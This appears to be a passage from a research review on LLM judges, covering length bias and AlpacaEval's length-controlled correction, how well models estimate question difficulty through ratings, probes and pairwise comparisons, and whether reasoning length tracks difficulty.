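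Much of the difference may come from pairs whose responses are close in quality. The judges declared far fewer ties than the annotators did. When an annotator saw a tie and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. But only one annotator labelled each pair, so other people might have disagreed with some of those ties.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, got a very different result when they correlated verdicts with the difference in length. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including several released in 2026, and none had a correlation above 0.011. They warn against generalising from this because they used a single prompt. The correlations also seem too small. Even if length had no effect, chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 or 0.02 in MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons. It would be surprising for all 21 judges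 to be this close to zero, so the calculation may have cancelled out some of the effect.

Three judges appear in all three of these 2026 studies:

| Judge | Preference for padding (−1 to 1) | Preference for longer responses, compared with people | Correlation of verdict with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 points | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 points | 0.003 |
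| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 points | 0.004 |

The padding test and the comparison of ordinary responses rank the judges differently. Claude did not favor padded responses but chose longer ordinary responses noticeably more often than people did, while Gemini favored padded responses but chose longer ordinary ones about as often as people did. A padding test measures whether a judge tolerates filler, but ordinary responses also differ in detail, structure and formatting. When Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. Two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on a sample of those pairs. If longer responses tend to have more formatting, some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for formatting.

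Of the three tests, the comparison with people is the most relevant to a developer who filters data, because it uses ordinary responses. But its result may not fully apply to filtering. All three tests show the judge two responses side by side, whereas a filter like AlpaGasus rates one at a time, and ChatGPT gave Alpaca's longest examples low ratings.

### Why longer responses win

Judges may have learned the preference from people, since developers train many language models on human ratings. People do tend to choose longer responses, and AlpacaEval originally left length uncontrolled because its human raters had similar biases. But most judges prefer longer responses more strongly than people do, and learning from people would not explain the difference. The judges also don't follow human preferences closely from one language to another. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, Hindi annotators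 preferred the longer response 77% of the time and the judges 74%, while in Norwegian the annotators preferred it 53% of the time and the judges 62%. With only 15 annotators for seven languages, some of the variation could reflect individual taste.

Longer responses may also win because they carry more information, which Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude is the main reason length affects verdicts. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, they varied length and content separately, with GPT-4 as the judge. A response pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details lost too. But responses that covered the subject more thoroughly beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

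This makes the preference more reasonable, but a response can contain more information than the user wanted. In one of their examples, the instruction is to decide whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a response of more than 575 words, while human readers preferred a much shorter one. Information can also distract judges from errors. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, where the more informative answer is sometimes the wrong choice. The judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to half.

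A third possible cause is the judge's instructions. Under the prompt that Lukassen and colleagues took from CALM, the judge must consider the "depth" and "level of detail" of each response but not let length influence the verdict, and it is hard to do both. Still, requests for detail can't explain everything. In the PRIMEAPE comparisons, the judges' excess preference for longer responses was 6.5 points on naturalness, which concerns only how human a response sounds compared with the other. It was 1.4 points on relevance, where completeness ought to matter more. However, the judges rated all five qualities together, so a good impression of one could have affected their ratings of the others.

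The second explanation has the best experimental support. GPT-4 rewarded added information and marked down repetition, and the newest judges also mark down filler. Judges still tend to rate extra detail more highly than human readers do, and neither human preferences nor prompt wording fully explains this.

### Holding length equal

Developers can't easily remove this tendency from a judge, but they can estimate its effect on a model's score and subtract it. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval does this with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's past verdicts. For each instruction *x*, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to the baseline *b*:

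$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

- The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a positive sum gives more.
- The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction.
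- In the length term, ℓ is the length of each response and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in length, a measure of how much they vary. The function tanh levels off, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
- In the instruction term, γ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each model. This term has nothing to do with length, but it makes the other estimates more precise.

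Dubois and colleagues fit these numbers to the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They then set the length term to zero, as if every pair of responses had been equally long, and average the predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{logistic}\!\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose a model's responses are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 1,000 characters longer on the other half, so the standard deviation of the length differences is 500 characters. Suppose also that the fitted model term is −0.2, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero.

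| Difference in length | Length term | Sum | Predicted win rate | With the length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | tanh(0) = 0 | −0.20 | 45% | 45% |
| 1,000 characters | tanh(2) = 0.96 | 0.76 | 68% | 45% |
| Average | | | 57% | 45% |

The model looks better than the baseline by raw win rate (57%), but worse when length is held equal (45%).

The same thing happened on the real leaderboard. A fine-tuned Mistral model had a raw win rate of 33.2%, more than double the 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its responses were more than twice as long. After the correction, the Mistral model scored 29.7% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. The correction also made it harder to raise a model's win rate by asking it for longer responses. The GPT-4 preview model's win rate, which had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

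The length correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's responses down to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the bad results to the responses' short length. Dubois and colleagues found that this could raise a truncated GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which cut the inflated score to 12.2%.

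A more basic objection is that the correction removes the effect of length whatever its cause. A model that wins because its response includes a step users need loses some of the credit. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if the responses were equally long. The finding that longer responses rate higher mainly because they contain more information lends this objection some support.

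The best evidence that length control doesn't mainly remove detail people value comes from human votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by which of two anonymous responses its users prefer. Length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. If it mainly removed valued detail, the correlation should have fallen. The comparison covers only 38 models, and an improvement of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But Arena users may like long responses too, which would make the corrected ranking match the Arena's less closely.

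Correcting for length still leaves some reward for detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled score of 21.6% when asked to be concise and 33.8% when asked for as much detail as possible. These scores are averages over hundreds of instructions, though, so we can't tell from them whether any particular response's length was justified.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each response with a reference of similar length. A response can then win by fitting more useful information into the same space, but it gets no credit for being both longer and more useful. They found that preference training improved the Tülu 2 models less on this length-matched test than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so some of the apparent improvement had come from longer responses.

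### When judges choose the data and mark the results

Length bias does more damage when it affects both the training data and the evaluation. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how developers use judges both to produce or filter training data and to evaluate models. If both judges rate long responses higher, the first selects long examples, the student model learns to write at length, and the second gives it a higher score whether or not it has become more useful.

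Yu and colleagues' length term addresses this during selection, and length-controlled AlpacaEval does so during evaluation. But any other bias that the two judges share, such as a bias toward lists, causes the same problem, and correcting for length does not remove it.

There is a good reason to use different models to write and judge responses, although doing so may not be enough. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges often favour responses from their own model family. In nine of the twelve combinations they tested, judges favoured these responses by 5 to 11 percentage points more than humans and unrelated judges did.

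However, judges from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. The five best judges in the study came from five companies, yet their agreement with one another (Cohen's kappa) was 0.46, while their agreement with people was only 0.28. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. Judges from the same family agreed barely more often than judges from different families. A second judge is therefore a weaker check than it appears, and a claim that filtering helped needs support from human readers or from tests with fixed answers.

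### Shorter answers that won

In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026), the students with the longest responses did not always win, which they would have done if judges simply rewarded length. The researchers asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic preference data. They estimated that a human-labelled example cost $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses to each, and Qwen3-32B chose the better response by majority vote over 32 attempts.

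The team trained three small models on each kind of data, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then by preference training. The two tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising forum posts. A different judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from existing human datasets.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as or better than human data. With human data, two of the three models surpassed their best synthetic result on the helpfulness task, but only when the team spent $13,000. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data.

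The students trained on synthetic data also wrote much shorter responses than those trained on human data. On the helpfulness task, they averaged 82 tokens, compared with 288 and 244 for students trained on two human datasets. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that length alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of synthetic data, although it may have affected individual comparisons.

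The summarisation result is weak evidence for this, because the judge was prompted to prefer concise summaries. The helpfulness prompt did not mention length, so that result is more informative, but the longer responses were not necessarily good. At budgets up to $1,000, the human-trained students were trained on at most 769 examples and did little better than the untrained models, which tend to ramble and averaged 372 tokens. The judge may have been choosing short, competent answers over long, rambling ones. It could do so and still prefer the longer of two good answers.

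The judge also did not reward brevity for its own sake. When the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, one model's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

The experiment still relies on language-model judges at both the start and the end, and the two models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, could share preferences unrelated to length. As a check, two of the researchers judged 50 of the helpfulness comparisons. One agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 72% of them and the other on 76%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 80%.

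## Can a model tell how hard a question is by reading it?

Language models can usually tell very hard questions from very easy ones, but they are much worse at ordering the questions in between. Researchers test this by comparing a model's difficulty ratings with an independent standard, which doesn't require training a model. Exam results are the best standard for how hard questions are for people. Expert opinion is easier to collect but less reliable. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) asked three professors to estimate what share of students would correctly answer true-or-false exam questions on machine learning. The professors could barely tell the easy questions from the hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 did better.

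### Do long questions get inflated ratings?

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's difficulty ratings with those of experts on 769 multiple-choice questions from university courses in quantum science. Three researchers in the field rated difficulty from 1 (the answer is immediate) to 5 (it is hard to see how to solve the problem), and the team used the median. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat-latest rated the same questions by the same criteria.

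The experts put most of the questions at level 2 or 3, and none at level 5. The model spread its labels almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, so it rated the questions harder overall. Minami and colleagues suspect that it may have identified that few questions were extreme, then picked among the three middle levels more or less at random. Random labels would be a bigger problem than uniformly high ones for a developer who only wants the hardest tenth of a dataset, because adding one level to every question keeps them in the right order.

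They also suggest that the questions' long statements and many equations inflated the ratings, much as length inflates judges' ratings of responses. They did not test this directly by lengthening a question without changing the problem and checking whether its rating rose.

An and Wang's *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) comes closest to testing the conjecture. Two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, wrote 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses and labeled each one easy, medium or hard. The questions with harder labels were longer, had longer answer options and more often contained numbers, but they did not contain more mathematical notation or code. These results fit the part of the conjecture about length but not the part about equations.

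Across the 311 questions that An and Wang used in class, the labels were also almost uncorrelated with the share of students who answered wrongly (0.06). Questions with longer answer options were, if anything, slightly easier (a correlation of −0.18).

However, the models wrote the questions and the labels together. A model trying to write a hard question may write a longer one, in which case the label caused the length. There was also little variation in difficulty to predict, since about 70% of the questions received no wrong answers from students.

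In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), language models wrote rubrics for judging medical exam questions, and the rubrics for comparing two questions included an instruction to give length little weight. Length might still influence a judge without such a rubric, so the conjecture remains open.

### Ratings and real exam results

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, ran a larger test with a better standard. They collected about 4,200 questions whose difficulty was known from real students' results:

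- 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students
- 793 questions from Cambridge tests of English reading
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, a US college admission test
- 1,385 SAT maths questions

The SAT questions were labeled only as easy, medium or hard, while the others had numerical difficulty scores. Each of 21 models was given a question with its correct answer and estimated the question's difficulty. The table gives Spearman correlations between the estimates and the students' results for some of the models.

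| Model | SAT maths | English reading | SAT reading and writing | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
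| Average of all 21 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

These correlations are weak to moderate. The models' difficulty estimates also clustered together and were generally too low compared with how students actually did. GPT-5-chat-latest overestimated the difficulty of the quantum questions, though its estimates there were compared with expert opinion. A developer therefore can't correct the ratings by shifting them all by the same amount.

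In all five cases where Li and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller version of the same model, the larger one had the higher average at judging a question's difficulty by reading it. They nevertheless conclude that larger models are not reliably better at this. A newer, stronger model can also do worse than an older one, as GPT-5 did clearly worse than GPT-4.1 on everything except the medical questions.

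The stronger models' ratings agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results, a pattern Li and colleagues call a "machine consensus". Part of the explanation is probably statistical. A weak model's ratings contain a lot of random error, which lowers their correlation with everything. As models improve, this error shrinks, and their ratings mostly reflect what the models have in common, such as similar training text and the ability to solve most of the questions. Agreement between models therefore rises quickly, but agreement with students rises only as far as the models' shared tendencies match what students find hard.

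Models can agree extremely closely on how hard a question is. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of how people and models judge maths problems, found an average correlation of 0.98 between the difficulty ratings of three OpenAI models, so a developer would learn hardly more from asking all three than from asking one. Combining models from different developers can still help a little. Li and colleagues averaged the estimates of the best models, which raised the correlation on SAT maths from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical questions adding models lowered it.

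### Why a strong judge misjudges a weak student

If a model judging difficulty can solve nearly every question, its own success or failure is a poor guide to which questions weaker solvers will find hard. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

The puzzle about the guard and the 36 rooms shows how this could distort a rating. A judge model that can produce the chessboard argument can solve the puzzle in four sentences, so it may rate a routine problem with six steps of arithmetic as harder. But a small student model that can do arithmetic and can't produce the chessboard argument will solve the routine problem and fail the puzzle. The judge has to predict which ideas the student lacks, and the text of the question doesn't contain that information.

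Li and colleagues tried to get around this by asking each model to act as a weak, average or strong student. In these roles, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the medical questions normally and 96.0% as a weak student. The prompts said little about what a weak student is like, and developers train models to give correct answers. Real weak students make particular mistakes, and the word "weak" doesn't specify which ones. The researchers acknowledge that examples of real students' errors might work better.

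Asking models to play a student when rating difficulty was no more dependable, and any one role could make the ratings better or worse. But averaging each model's ratings across roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out, not to the models imitating students well. If they are right, a developer could get some of the same benefit by asking for the rating several times in different words and averaging the results.

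Simulating students may still be worth pursuing. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used maths problems from a US national school assessment. When the researchers asked models directly what percentage of students would solve a problem, the answers barely correlated with the real percentages. Estimates based on simulated students did better.

In data selection, the student is usually another model, so the judge needs to predict which questions a model will fail. Like Bao and colleagues, *RIDE* (2025) found only a loose match between models' error rates on maths problems and how hard humans find them (a correlation of 0.34). Even a judge that predicted human difficulty perfectly would therefore only roughly predict which questions a small model will fail.

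The ratings are also weak predictors of which questions the judge itself gets wrong. In Li and colleagues' data, when a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models were estimating difficulty for students and could see the correct answer.

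### Reading difficulty from a model's internal activity

Asking is not the only way to get an estimate out of a model. As it reads a question, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers:

$$\hat{d} = b + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations at one layer and one token, and *d̂* is the predicted difficulty. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to questions whose difficulty they already know, then test the formula on new ones. The language model doesn't change and doesn't have to write anything.

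In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 models. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for human contestants. The correlation was 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose difficulty scores came from language models' results.

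Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and school word problems probably cover a much narrower range of difficulty than contest problems, which by itself lowers a correlation. Their view is supported more directly by a second result. As they trained a small maths model by reinforcement learning, probes for human difficulty on the contest problems stayed accurate or improved, while probes for the model-based scores lost up to half their accuracy in some layers.

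The probes' 0.88 can't be compared directly with the 0.41 that models averaged on SAT maths, so the gap doesn't show that models encode a question's difficulty but can't report it. The main problem is that each probe was trained on 400 questions with known difficulty, while the judges in the student study were given no examples. The questions and the difficulty scales also differed. Lugoloobi and Russell argue for something close to this conclusion, but they rely on earlier work for the claim that models rate difficulty badly when asked, and did not ask their own 60 models.

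It is also unclear what the probes detect. A probe on a model with only half a billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.82 on the competition problems, though a model that small can't solve many of them. The probe may be detecting topics and phrasings typical of harder contest problems, rather than anything about the work of solving them. If so, it could fail on synthetic questions written in a different style.

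A developer with a few hundred questions of known difficulty can easily try a probe. Difficulty can also be defined by how hard the model itself finds each question. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to predict which questions that model will find hard, before it generates an answer. This method is faster than the others the paper tests.

### Comparing questions two at a time

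The other alternative to a score out of 10 is to show the judge two questions and ask which is harder, so the answer doesn't depend on what a 7 means. Deita's complexity scorer used a similar idea and was trained on scores ChatGPT gave to several versions of an instruction side by side.

Comparisons give a list of verdicts, and a developer needs a scale. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s. It gives each question *i* a difficulty score *β*ᵢ and assumes that the chance of the judge calling *i* harder than *j* depends only on the difference between their scores. *SynthRL* (2025), which uses the model to sort test questions into easy, medium and hard, gives it in this form:

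$$P(i \text{ harder than } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Suppose a judge compares questions A and B 15 times and rates A harder 10 times. It also compares B and C 15 times and rates B harder 10 times.

1. Only differences matter, so C's score can be set to 0.
2. The odds that B beats C are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1. B's score is the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69.
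3. The odds that A beats B are also 2 to 1, so A's score is 0.69 higher than B's, or 1.39.
4. The formula now predicts that A would beat C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, although the judge never compared them.

Step 4 makes the method practical, because each question needs to be compared with only some of the others. Real verdicts are less consistent, so a computer searches for the scores that make them most probable. A question that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so researchers usually add a small penalty for extreme scores.

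In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested both kinds of judgment against real exam results. They used the same 667 medical licensing questions as Li and colleagues, and 528 from PANCE, the US exam for physician assistants. Six open models rated each question once from 0 to 100. The models also compared each question with at least 40 others, seeing every pair in both orders. If a model's verdict changed with the order, each question got half a win. The table shows how four of the models' judgments correlated with difficulty for real candidates.

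| Judge | Medical licensing, single rating | Medical licensing, pairs | PANCE, single rating | PANCE, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.318 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.062 |

Pairwise comparison did better in 11 of the 12 tests, all except Gemma 3 on PANCE. Gemma 3 gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of those pairs, but its verdicts were barely more accurate than guessing, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. More comparisons didn't improve its results. Xiong and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Raina and Gales, in which difficulty had a correlation of 0.404 with ChatGPT's comparisons of reading questions and 0.183 with its separate ratings.

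Some of the advantage of comparisons may come from prompting the judge more often. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the benefit of 40. Because each pair is shown twice, that still takes 10 to 15 prompts per question, compared with one for a single rating. With five comparisons per question, Gemma 4 scored 0.384 on the licensing questions, still better than its single ratings, but 0.402 on PANCE, slightly worse than them. The researchers did not test the average of several separate ratings, which would have been the fairer comparison. Averaging did help in the student study.

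Using a better model can improve difficulty ratings as much as using a better format. Single ratings from Claude Opus 5 had correlations of 0.443 and 0.488 on the part of each exam set aside for testing. The researchers matched this with open models only by combining one model's comparisons with other information, including how confidently open models answered the questions. Claude's result on the licensing questions is also well above GPT-5's 0.36 in the student study. This is some evidence that newer models are getting better at the task, although the two studies used different prompts and Claude rated only 201 of the questions.

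*Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,876 competition algebra problems, and the resulting scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with what the paper calls human labels. But many of those labels describe the competition a problem came from, not how contestants did on it, and GPT-4o assigned some of them. Two models can agree that a problem looks olympiad-level without being able to predict how many people would solve it. The problems that o3 and Gemini got wrong were not necessarily the ones they had judged hardest.

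The wide range of difficulty in that dataset also makes the task easier. In the medical study, Gemma 4 was right on about 64% of all pairs but on more than 80% of those with the largest gaps in difficulty. A pool of synthetic instructions that runs from simple requests to olympiad problems contains many such pairs, so a judge should be able to divide it roughly into easy and hard. Choosing the hardest tenth of a set of similar maths problems is closer to the medical task, where no judge's correlation reached 0.5.

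## Do harder questions draw longer reasoning?

Models tend to write longer responses to harder questions. But when a model tries the same question several times, its longer attempts are more often wrong. A long response may therefore mean that the question is hard, that the attempt went badly, or both.

A developer who doubts that a judge can tell how hard a question is by reading it can have a model answer the question and count the words. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *NaturalReasoning* to show that their dataset of 2.8 million questions, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote from web documents, was difficult. They reasoned that "longer chain-of-thoughts typically correspond to more complex questions". They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a random tenth of the questions in their dataset and in several others. NaturalReasoning had the highest median response length, at 434 words, followed by OpenMathInstruct-2,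 a set of synthetic maths problems, at 354.

NaturalReasoning may well be the harder dataset, but this comparison can't show that because the datasets differ in much more than difficulty. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains only maths, while NaturalReasoning also covers physics, law, economics and other subjects, and about half of its questions have reference answers of ten words or more. A question that asks for an explanation will draw several paragraphs even if it is easy, whereas the response to a maths problem can end as soon as the model reaches a number. The comparison also doesn't account for whether Llama answered correctly.

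### Why harder questions might take more text

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, spell out the argument behind the assumption. They wanted to train a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer, but only after a serious attempt, so they needed a measure of how much effort a problem deserves. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

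1. Solving a problem takes a certain amount of computation.
2. Each step of written reasoning does a small piece of that computation.
3. A harder problem needs more computation, so it takes more steps and more text.

Zhao and colleagues argue that finding a solution can take far longer than writing it down, so the puzzle about the guard and the 36 rooms, which is hard but has a short solution, need not be a counterexample. For the class of problems called NP-complete, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long.

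This reply holds only if the model writes down its search. Reasoning models do, but chat models, such as the Llama 3.3 70B that Yuan and colleagues used, mostly write only the solution.

The argument also depends on three unstated assumptions. The first is that difficulty comes from the number of steps, but a model can answer a question about an obscure fact in one line and still get it wrong. The second is that a step takes about as many words in one subject as in another. The third is that the model keeps reasoning until it has solved the problem and then stops.

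Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested whether models stop reasoning once they have the right answer. They cut reasoning traces off after each line and made the model answer immediately, mostly on questions about images. When models could solve a question, they often had the right answer near the start of the trace, or before any reasoning, and then kept writing. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that length is a poor proxy for difficulty.

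That conclusion is a bit too strong. A model that gets a chance to answer after every line will sometimes be right by luck, which makes the necessary reasoning look shorter than it is. The full traces were also longer on the harder benchmarks than on the easier ones. If a model doubled the length of every trace, ranking the questions by length would still give the same order. Unnecessary text makes length a worse proxy for difficulty only if the model writes more of it on some questions than on others for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

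### Comparing different questions

Early evidence came from competition maths. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) sorted 5,409 problems from US national contests into six levels, based on expert guidance about how hard each contest is. All ten models tested wrote longer responses at the harder levels, but only two of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, were reasoning models.

Human-written solutions also got longer at the harder levels. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from their training data how long solutions to each kind of problem usually are. If so, a model might write a long response because a problem looks like an olympiad problem, whether or not it needs the extra steps. Response length would then partly reflect how hard the problem looks, as a judge's difficulty rating does.

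Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured difficulty by solve rate instead of contest level. Four reasoning models attempted each of 90 competition maths problems 20 times. For each model, the team split the problems into three equal groups by how often that model solved them. The middle columns of the table show the average length of the reasoning trace in tokens. The last two show the model's accuracy when only its shortest or only its longest attempt at each problem is counted.

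| Model | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | Accuracy, shortest attempt | Accuracy, longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 5,700 | 14,600 | 16,600 | 63.4% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 5,300 | 13,300 | 15,700 | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,400 | 15,600 | 22,300 | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 13,000 | 15,500 | 28,400 | 83.3% | 58.9% |

Every model wrote two to three times as much on the hardest third of problems as on the easiest. Correct attempts also got longer, so the increase wasn't only due to failed attempts, which tend to be long and are more common on hard problems. LN-Super-49B's correct attempts grew from 5,300 tokens on the easiest third to 12,400 on the hardest, and R1-670B's grew from 13,000 to 23,000.

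The same tendency appears outside competition maths. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) took 500 problems from each of three areas: competitive programming, maths, and logic problems that ask whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models, and harder problems drew longer output in all three areas. Their difficulty scores correlated at only 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures, such as contest ratings and the number of logical conditions, so the result mainly concerns problems that are hard for models.

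*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares models' token counts with the time people took on the same items. Abductive reasoning means finding the likeliest explanation for a set of facts. People took longer on longer items (a correlation of 0.669), so if models also write more about longer items, item length alone could make the two measures correlate. After the researchers removed the effect of item length from both measures, gpt-oss-120b's token counts were still clearly linked to human response time.

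### What happens on the hardest questions

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on puzzles of graded difficulty, token counts kept rising as the puzzles got harder, though this doesn't always happen. Average output grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on those that are hard for people. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% over the same range, so the models produced long outputs even when they were unlikely to succeed.

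*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a different pattern on very hard maths problems, which it sorts into four levels. From the lowest level to the highest, average output fell from 62,800 tokens to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 26,800 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose slightly for Kimi K2.6, from 59,200 to 64,100. The models also switched strategy more often per thousand tokens on the harder problems. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the models abandoned each approach sooner.

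The type of task may explain the difference. A model can always try another move in a puzzle with fixed rules, but it may run out of ideas on a research-level problem. A developer who keeps the questions with the longest responses could therefore favour fairly hard questions over the hardest ones.

### Comparing attempts at one question

The last two columns of the table above compare accuracy on the shortest and longest attempts at each problem. LN-Super-49B's shortest attempts were right 63.4% of the time and its longest 28.9%, a difference of 34.5 points.

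An invented example shows how both patterns can hold at once. A model makes four attempts at each of three questions, with these lengths in tokens:

| Question | Solve rate | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 1,000; 1,500; 2,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 50% | 3,000; 4,000 | 6,000; 11,000 | 6,000 |
| Hard | 25% | 5,000 | 8,000; 10,000; 13,000 | 9,000 |

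Average length rises as the solve rate falls, so it ranks the three questions correctly by difficulty. Within each row, every correct attempt is shorter than every wrong one. But the correct attempt at the hard question is longer than the wrong attempt at the easy one, so whether 5,000 tokens is long depends on the question.

Suppose a developer uses length to choose responses and keeps the three longest of all twelve attempts. Those attempts, at 13,000, 11,000 and 10,000 tokens, are all wrong. If the developer instead uses average length to choose the hard question, then keeps its shortest attempt, the result is a correct solution to a hard question.

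Comparing correct and wrong attempts across the whole collection would mix up the two patterns. The six correct attempts average 2,750 tokens and the six wrong ones 8,583, a gap of 5,833. Part of this gap comes from the hard question having more wrong attempts and longer attempts, both correct and wrong.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed this effect by measuring each attempt against the others at the same question. If *L*ᵢⱼ is the length of attempt *j* at question *i*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they subtracted the question's averages from both:

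$$\tilde{L}_{ij} = L_{ij} - \bar{L}_i, \qquad \tilde{c}_{ij} = c_{ij} - \bar{c}_i$$

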